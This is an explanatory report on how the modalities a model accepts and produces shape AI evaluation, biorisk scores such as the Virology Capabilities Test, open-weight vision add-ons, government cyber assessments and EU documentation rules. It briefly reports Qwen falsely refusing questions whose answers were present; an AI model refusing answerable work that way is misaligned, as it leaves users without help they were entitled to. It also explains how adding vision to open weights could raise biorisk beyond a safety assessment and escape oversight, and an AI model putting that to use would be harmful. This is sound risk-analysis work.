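Shih and colleagues suggest that these models may already be fairly mature at understanding sound and events over time. A simpler explanation is that identifying a style of music is easier than solving a hard mathematics problem. Their experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, because no question appears in more than one modality. Li and Shi presented the same facts as text, images and speech, changing only the form, so their comparison is much better evidence about modality.

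Comparisons within a column are safer. Gemini scored highest in all four, according to both the judge and the average of the three human graders, although one grader put Qwen slightly ahead on audio. The order of the other two models depends on the column. The judge scored Phi-4 above Qwen on text (2.45 to 1.15) but below it on audio (2.82 to 3.38). Qwen's low text score is partly due to false refusals, where it said a question was impossible to answer even though the answer was in the passage, so its higher audio score is weak evidence that it understands sound better than text.

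### One system for every modality

Evaluators usually need separate software for text, images, audio and video, each with its own prompts, file formats and scoring rules. In September 2026, Lee and colleagues, mostly at NAVER Cloud, described OmniEvaluator, which connects existing programs. It links four ways of running models to four evaluation frameworks through a common record format, so it needs eight adapters instead of the 16 required to connect every pair directly. Users can run more than a thousand benchmarks from one interface, including 54 of the 72 in the Qwen3.5-Omni report.

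Each run saves all its settings, including the number of frames and the sampling method for video. The results page leaves a blank where a model has no result, so readers can see which modalities nobody has tested.

Lee and colleagues also measured how much a score can depend on the scoring software. POPE tests whether a model can tell if an object is in a picture. Under one framework, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B scored 88.4% on it when the prompt asked for a single word and 0.0% when the prompt asked for an answer "in an appropriate format". With the second prompt, the model answered in full sentences, such as one stating that there was a snowboard in the image, but the scoring rule accepted only "yes" or "no".

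To fix this, they trained a small verifier to check whether the model's answer to a question matches the reference answer. It reduced the drop on POPE from 88.4 points to 1.3. On MMStar, changing the prompt in the same framework still lowered the model's verified score from 61.5 to 48.0, so the new prompt had probably made its answers worse. The verifier was right on 85.0% of 1,566 cases that people had checked, compared with 82.8% for GPT-5.4-mini and 90.4% for Claude Opus 4.8.

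The main saving is in grading. Lee and colleagues estimate that grading 129,626 answers from 32 benchmarks once would cost about $49 with GPT-5.4-mini and $324 with GPT-5.5. A developer that repeated this 250 times while training a model would pay about $12,000 with GPT-5.4-mini or $70,000 with Claude Opus 4.8. The verifier runs on an ordinary processor at almost no extra cost.

These estimates don't include the cost of running the models being tested. They are based on an average of 69 input tokens per video question, enough for the text but not for any video. If each of the 31,260 video questions came with a one-minute clip, sending them to Gemini 4 Argon at its introductory price would cost about $1,100 at the higher resolution, more than 20 times the cost of grading every modality with GPT-5.4-mini.

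Testing models with the same software doesn't guarantee valid scores. On the system's own results page, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 13.3% on MMBench, a general image test, while the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 90.3%. The larger model's run almost certainly went wrong, perhaps because the software cut off its answers or couldn't parse them. The page also averages verifier scores across benchmarks. These averages are comparable only between models tested on the same benchmarks, because benchmarks differ in difficulty even when they're all scored from 0 to 100.

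OmniEvaluator also grades only text answers. It can test whether a model understood a recording, but its verifier can't judge a generated image or a spoken reply. Lee and colleagues leave both to future work.

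## How does modality coverage change the assessment of risk?

Before releasing a model, leading developers test whether it could help someone cause serious harm, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks. Some of these tests include pictures, so evaluators have the same difficulty with text-only models as on HLE. Losing points because it can't accept images makes a model look weak in a product ranking, but safe in a risk assessment.

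A modality can affect risk in three ways. An input can give the model information it needs to help, as when a user uploads a photo of a failed experiment. An output can do harm by itself, as when a cloned voice persuades someone to transfer money. Each input and output is also a channel that the developer's safeguards have to cover. No single test measures all of this. A virology exam can show how well a model interprets laboratory photos, but it doesn't test voice cloning.

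### The Virology Capabilities Test

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) tests knowledge of how to fix laboratory work that has gone wrong. SecureBio, a pandemic prevention organization, developed it with the Center for AI Safety. Ho and Berg, in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, count it among the three most common public benchmarks for biological risk.

Images matter here because virologists often diagnose problems by eye. In *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, a virologist recalls showing colleagues pictures of cells and gels to get advice, and SecureBio's test imitates this kind of conversation. SecureBio collected over 500 questions from 68 experts with an average of nearly six years of research experience. Other experts reviewed each question without knowing who wrote it. SecureBio then dropped any that non-experts could answer by searching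 the web. Of the 322 remaining questions, 221 include an image and 101 are text only.

Each question describes a laboratory scenario, followed by four to ten statements. A model gets credit only if it picks every true statement and no false ones. With four statements there are 15 possible answers (assuming at least one is true), and with ten there are 1,023, so a random guess is right less than 7% of the time. A model that answers without seeing the picture is therefore much less likely to be right by luck than on an ordinary four-option question with one right answer, where a random guess is right 25% of the time. It may still be able to work out the answer from a detailed written scenario.

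Human experts averaged 22.1% on questions SecureBio gave them from their own specialties. When SecureBio published the test, OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the whole test and beat 94% of the virologists on the questions they had answered. Newer models are further ahead. The later figures below come from SecureBio's April 2026 tests of an early version of GPT-5.5, SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

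| Test taker | Score | Tested by |
|---|---|---|
| Human virologists, in their own specialties | 22.1% | SecureBio |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024 version) | 33.6% | SecureBio |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.6% | SecureBio |
| o3 | 43.8% | SecureBio |
| GPT-5.5, early version | 52.0% | SecureBio |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, without the Codex harness | About 54% | SecureBio |
| GPT-6 Astra | 55.8% | OpenAI |

Astra's score would probably be higher if it had tried every question. SecureBio saw no refusals from GPT-5.5, but Astra declined some questions because OpenAI trains its models to avoid certain biology requests. OpenAI also reports a score of 63.1%, which counts refusals as correct. The 7.3-point difference equals about 24 questions.

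The low human average partly reflects disagreement among experts as well as mistakes. SecureBio's answer key records what a few virologists agreed on, and individual experts often disagree with that consensus. SecureBio suggests that models do well because their training data contains so much of the field's shared opinion. It also found a few questions on which AI models consistently disagreed with the key, so some answers marked wrong may be right.

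People also disagree about how much danger a high score indicates. SecureBio points out that the test covers methods researchers use every day and excludes some material as too hazardous. *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025), a commentary that AI Frontiers published with the test, argues that the score is still a reasonable proxy for danger because the same skill serves harmful and legitimate work equally well. One objection is that anyone who can ask such detailed questions must already know a lot of virology. SecureBio partly accepts this, but replies that tutorials and AI models can bring a beginner to the point of needing expert advice. The main uncertainty is whether good answers lead to better results in a real laboratory. OpenAI acknowledges that further laboratory studies could change its conclusion.

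Developers nevertheless use the score in their decisions. OpenAI compares it with a threshold of 31%, which it estimates would put a human expert in the top fifth. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 includes the test among the evaluations for CB-1, the lower of the company's two thresholds for chemical and biological risk.

For the higher threshold, CB-2, Anthropic also watches expert teams work with the model. Mowshowitz reports in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that graders estimated the teams' reports would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic decided the model had not reached CB-2. An exercise like this has no fixed share of image questions, since participants can presumably give the model any files they need.

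### What a text-only model's score can show

Images appear in 68.6% of the virology questions, compared with 27.2% of HLE-Diamond questions. If an evaluator counts the virology questions with images as wrong, a text-only model can score at most 31.4%. It would have to answer at least 100 of the 101 text questions correctly to cross OpenAI's threshold of 31%. A model that answered 60% of them correctly would score 18.8% overall, below the average human expert, even though it far outperformed most experts on the text questions.

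The text-only subset avoids this problem. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses it to test Beam, an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters. The report excludes 172 of 279 questions because they need images, and gives a human average of 21.1% on the remaining 107. SecureBio's original set had 322 questions, of which 101 were text only, so Beam's score may not be comparable with older scores on the subset.

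Human experts averaged 21.1% on the subset of text questions and 22.1% on the full test. This is some evidence that the subset isn't easier, although the averages come from different sets of questions. The subset gives less precise results. For a model that gets half the questions right, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points on the subset's 101 questions and 5.5 on all 322.

SecureBio publishes separate charts for the full test and the text-only subset, so readers can compare a text-only open-weight model with a multimodal one on the same questions. Beam's subset score is not comparable with GPT-5.5's 52.0% on the full test. If the two models scored the same on the subset, readers could reasonably conclude that they were about equally good at solving virology problems described in words, but not that Beam was equally useful to someone with a photo of a failed experiment.

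Lack of vision probably limits a model's usefulness to beginners more than to experts. An experienced virologist can describe a photo in words without losing much, but a beginner may not know which features are important and would benefit more from a model that accepts images. OpenAI's High threshold for biology concerns help to "novice" actors, so the image questions are directly relevant to it.

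Evaluators also have to decide how to score questions a model can't read. Scoring them as zero is cautious in a product comparison, because it avoids crediting a model for something it can't do, but it is the least cautious choice in a risk assessment. OpenAI counts refusals as correct, which works for Astra because it refused relatively few questions. Applying the same rule to unreadable images would give every text-only model at least 68.6%, well above Astra. Neither zero nor full credit is a sensible estimate of what a text-only model could do.

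Other biology tests can provide some of the missing evidence. OpenAI uses four tests for its High threshold and describes only the virology test as multimodal.

| Test | Threshold | GPT-6 Astra | Counting refusals as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
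| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Without the virology test, Astra would still exceed the threshold on two of the remaining three tests, though on one only after the adjustment for refusals. A text-only model with the same knowledge could therefore raise the same concern.

SecureBio's three other knowledge tests are also text only. One of them, the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, covers the pathogens that a panel of experts considered most open to misuse. GPT-5.5 scored 64.7% on it. An evaluator can learn more about whether a text-only model is dangerous from a complete result on that test than from an incomplete one on the VCT.

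### Adding vision to open weights

A company that sells access to a model through an API decides which inputs the model accepts, but it gives up that control if it releases the weights. Anyone with enough computing power can then attach an image encoder and train the combined system to use the encoder's vectors alongside text.

Researchers have been adding image input to text-only open-weight models for years. In 2023, Haotian Liu and colleagues made LLaVA by connecting an existing image encoder to Vicuna, one such model. A later version with 13 billion parameters took about a day to train on eight data-center chips. Doing the same for a model as large as Beam would take much more hardware, but still a small fraction of what its original training required.

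The table shows how adding vision to a hypothetical text-only model could affect a finding of low risk. The model gets 50% of the text questions on the VCT right, and its accuracy on the image questions varies across the table.

| Accuracy on image questions | Score on the full test | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (no vision) | 15.7% | Below the human average of 22.1% |
| 10% | 22.5% | About the human average |
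| 25% | 32.8% | Above OpenAI's 31% threshold |
| 50% | 50.0% | Close to GPT-5.5 |

The model would cross OpenAI's threshold once it answered about 22% of the image questions correctly, less than half its accuracy on text. A fairly poor vision component would be enough, because the model already had most of the relevant knowledge and the component only has to connect that knowledge to the picture.

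Users may not need to change a text-only model's weights to use it with images. Gemma 4 and other open-weight models already accept images, and a pipeline could pass their descriptions of those images to the text-only model. This would probably work less well than native vision because a description may leave out the detail that matters, as with the captions in MultivationBench. Even so, the inputs a model accepts don't fully determine what its users can do with images.

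Adding an image encoder to a text-only model may create less risk than the worst case suggests. The encoder may handle everyday photos well but do poorly on gels or microscope images, which rarely appear in general training data. Training on images can also weaken the model's other abilities. And if an equally capable open-weight model already accepts images, people could use that instead, so adding vision to another model creates little extra risk. The problem is most serious when the text-only model has more biology knowledge than any open-weight model that accepts images.

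A developer can base its decision about risk on the test's text-only subset and treat image support as something that may come later. It could also attach an existing image encoder and run the full test, to measure the model's performance with images instead of guessing. A finding of low risk because the model can't process images is reasonable for a model behind an API, as long as the developer repeats the assessment before adding image support. With open weights, nobody can ensure that the assessment is repeated before someone adds image support.

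### How government evaluators compare models

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) avoids the problem mainly through its choice of tests. In April 2026, CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight Chinese model, on nine benchmarks in cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. None is an image test or a virology test. The closest to an image test is ARC-AGI-2, but evaluators normally give its puzzles to language models as rows of digits. CAISI concluded that DeepSeek was about eight months behind the leading US models, and did not discuss in its published evaluation which inputs the models accept.

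This is in effect common-subset scoring applied to whole benchmarks. It makes the comparison fair for work done in text, and CAISI couldn't choose tests after seeing the results because it had committed to the set of benchmarks beforehand. But the eight-month gap doesn't show how the models would compare on laboratory photos. It also doesn't measure biological risk, because the natural science tests cover biology only as part of general scientific reasoning and knowledge.

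CAISI was missing some results for other reasons. It gave GPT-5.4 mini no ARC-AGI-2 score because of technical problems, and it estimated DeepSeek's cybersecurity score from a sample of the tasks. Its method for combining results resembles the Epoch index's, so it works despite such gaps, but missing image results could distort its estimates in the same way.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has also focused on cybersecurity when comparing open-weight models. It tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on narrow cyber tasks and on longer attacks against simulated networks. In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, shortly before the planned release of its weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of a 32-step simulated attack on average, compared with 28.5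 for the most capable US models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

Differences in modality coverage probably affect these results very little, since a model attacks a simulated network mostly by reading text and writing commands. The institutes can therefore draw firmer conclusions from cybersecurity tests than from the VCT when they compare models with different inputs. Those conclusions don't carry over to biology. A model well behind in cybersecurity could still be close to the leaders in virology, and neither institute's published comparison would show it.

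### Does wider coverage mean greater danger?

A model that supports more modalities is not necessarily riskier. GPT-6 Astra returns only text, yet it was the first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's system for tracking severe risks. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), this means that with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

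Text is enough for hacking because a harness can give a model access to a command line, where a computer runs the model's text as instructions. Being able to generate a convincing video of a hacker at work does not help a model break into a network.

OpenAI rates Astra at the Critical level in cybersecurity, at the lower High level in biology and chemistry, and below High in AI self-improvement. The model accepts and returns the same modalities in all three domains, so modality coverage can't explain why the ratings differ. The model's knowledge, its planning ability and the tools it can use matter more.

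Modalities can still matter. Astra accepts images, and a version that didn't would almost certainly do worse on the VCT. Adding an input to a model usually increases what a user can do with it. But this rule doesn't hold when comparing different models, because their abilities often differ by much more than one extra input would add. Qwen3.5-Omni and Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash both support more modalities than Astra, but that is no reason to think either is better at cyberattacks.

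Gemini 4 Argon also accepts more modalities than Astra. Mowshowitz quotes Google as finding that it cannot rule out that Argon, without safeguards, is approaching the company's first critical levels for help with cyberattacks and for dangerous biological information. Google and OpenAI define their levels differently and run different tests, so their ratings don't establish which model is more dangerous, even though Google's finding sounds less serious.

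### Voices, images and video

Generated media can do harm without giving anyone technical knowledge. A fake recording of a company director or a fabricated video of a politician can deceive people as soon as they hear or see it. Text can also deceive, but many people still treat a familiar voice or a video as evidence that something happened. A media model could therefore need strict safeguards even if it scored zero on the VCT.

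In the May 2026 model card for Gemini Omni Flash, Google DeepMind considers both deliberate misuse and harmful results from ordinary requests. It applies filters to the finished product and adds SynthID, a digital watermark that identifies a video as AI-generated. The model can also change what a person says in an existing video, but Google restricted that feature while it worked out how to offer it safely.

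The card includes no score for how convincing such an edit would be. For this kind of risk, an outsider may learn more from a withheld feature than from a benchmark, because withholding it shows that the developer considered the danger serious enough to give up something customers want. Someone assessing the current product needs a support table based on what users can do, which would omit speech editing. Assessing what would happen if the weights leaked requires a table based on what the network can do, which would include it.

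Watermarks help a platform or journalist check where a video came from, but they don't stop anyone from making it or protect a viewer who never checks. They also identify only the output of models that add them. AI Frontiers noted in August 2026 that new EU and California laws require AI companies to mark the media their models produce.

Tool use complicates the assessment of text-output models. Astra can call OpenAI's image tool, so assessors have to test the two together to cover both the risk from fabricated pictures and Astra's part in determining the requests.

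### Safeguards for each input and output

A safeguard that works for typed text may not work for the same request in a picture or a recording. Developers therefore have to test each modality separately, even when the model has the same knowledge in all of them.

OpenAI tests Astra's image input by sending the model forbidden requests that combine text and images, then measuring how often it responds safely. Astra generally did better than GPT-5.6 Sol. It did worse on hateful content, but the difference was not statistically significant. These tests measure how the model responds to such requests, whereas the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) measures what it is able to do. How much virology a model knows doesn't determine how reliably it refuses to share it.

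A text-only model has no results on image safety tests because it can't process images, so it also lacks the risks those tests measure. That changes if the model's weights are open and someone adds vision to it. Reflection AI reports that Beam refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests and complies with 81.5% of harmless ones. Those figures apply to Beam as released, so they don't show how a modified version would respond to images.

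A model that generates speech directly, unlike a pipeline that writes text first and then converts it to speech, may start talking before the developer's software has finished checking the answer. A transcript also can't show whether the voice sounds like a particular person, so voice models need tests of the sound as well as the words.

### How far a flagship's findings carry over

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) organizes its frontier safety tests by type of harm: weapons of mass destruction, cybersecurity, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It also groups its tests of misuse safeguards by harm, separating cybersecurity from chemical and biological harm. None of these headings names a modality, so readers can't tell from "Cybersecurity" whether Argon worked only from text or also from screenshots and video. Because Argon accepts all of these, readers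 need to know each test's inputs to understand what its result covers.

A long report can still lack that kind of detail. Mowshowitz counts 217 pages in the report and welcomes the extra material, but complains that scores often came without enough explanation to show what they meant.

Whether findings about one model apply to others in its family depends mostly on whether they are the same network. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same network, and Mowshowitz explains that Mythos just has more permissive safeguards, mainly in biology and cybersecurity. Findings about what one can do should therefore apply to the other, but findings about what it refuses to do may not.

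Google's models for speech, images, music and video have their own model cards, and findings about its flagship, Argon, apply to them only in part. If a flagship can't give useful advice about weapons, a smaller model trained on similar data probably can't either. This inference holds only when the smaller model is weaker in the relevant subject and the flagship's result is reassuring. Google couldn't rule out that Argon was approaching two of its critical levels for misuse, so Argon's results in those areas can't provide reassurance about the other models.

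The model card for Omni Flash contains no results of its own on weapons, cybersecurity, AI research or harmful manipulation. It links instead to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), which covers those risks for an older flagship model. The report is reasonable supporting evidence that a video model won't be unusually good at designing weapons. It is much weaker evidence about manipulation, because a finding about written arguments may not apply to a realistic video of someone the viewer trusts.

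Findings about one modality may not fully apply to another, even within the same model. GPT-4o handled text, images and speech, but OpenAI noted in the model's 2024 system card that most of the Preparedness tests and outside assessments focused on text and vision. This focus makes sense for biology, since the model can probably convey the same knowledge in speech as in writing. It is less safe to assume that text results on persuasion apply to speech, because tone of voice also helps persuade people.

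OpenAI has used one system card for several related products. In September 2026 it added appendices to Astra's card covering two other models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and "dots", which are agents that run on Astra. A shared card makes it easier to see which results belong to which model. An appendix on a voice or video model would need new tests of that model's output, because the flagship has no equivalent results to reuse.

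### What EU rules say about modality

The EU's AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model by its ability to perform a wide range of tasks competently. That is hard to measure, so the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 provide a simpler indicator. A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training used more than 10²³ computing operations and it can generate written or spoken language, or generate images or video from text.

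Only the outputs matter for this indicator, so a text-only model and one that also accepts photos, sound and video count the same if both write text. The Commission reasons that language has an especially wide range of uses, while image and video generators are narrower but still flexible enough to include. The indicator isn't decisive, however. The guidelines give the example of a model that only transcribes speech, which produces text and may exceed the computing threshold but does too narrow a job to be general-purpose.

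The Act sets a separate threshold for models with systemic risk, which have stricter safety obligations. It presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, whatever its modalities. The Commission can also designate a model below that level, and an annex to the Act lists input and output modalities among the factors it should consider. The annex gives biological sequences as an example of a specific type of input or output. This seems wise, because OpenAI's newer biology tests require models to make predictions from protein and virus sequences, and a table with columns only for text, images, audio and video would not show that ability separately from text.

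The EU's voluntary Code of Practice, which helps developers comply with the Act, includes a Model Documentation Form. Developers use it to record which modalities a model accepts and produces, including text, images, audio and video, and the maximum size of each, where one exists. A completed form for Argon would show whether the model accepts video and how much. But developers give the form to regulators and to companies that build on their models, and don't have to publish it, so an independent evaluator may never see it.

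Open-weight models can escape even this requirement. The Act exempts models with a free and open-source license from the documentation rules unless they have systemic risk. For Beam, a common estimate of the computing used in pretraining multiplies active parameters by training tokens, then by six:

6 × 23.4 billion × 23.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

This is well above the general-purpose threshold and about a third of the systemic-risk threshold of 10²⁵. Reflection AI then ran four weeks of reinforcement learning on about 10,500 chips, which also counts toward the total and might take it past 10²⁵. Whether Beam's documentation is compulsory could therefore depend on how much computing its later training used and on the terms of its license.

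The guidelines also say that someone who modifies a model normally takes on a developer's obligations only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original. Training Beam on 100 billion tokens to accept images would take about 1.4 × 10²² operations by the same estimate, or 0.4% of the computing used in its pretraining. Whoever did it would probably have no duty under these rules to record that the model now accepts images.
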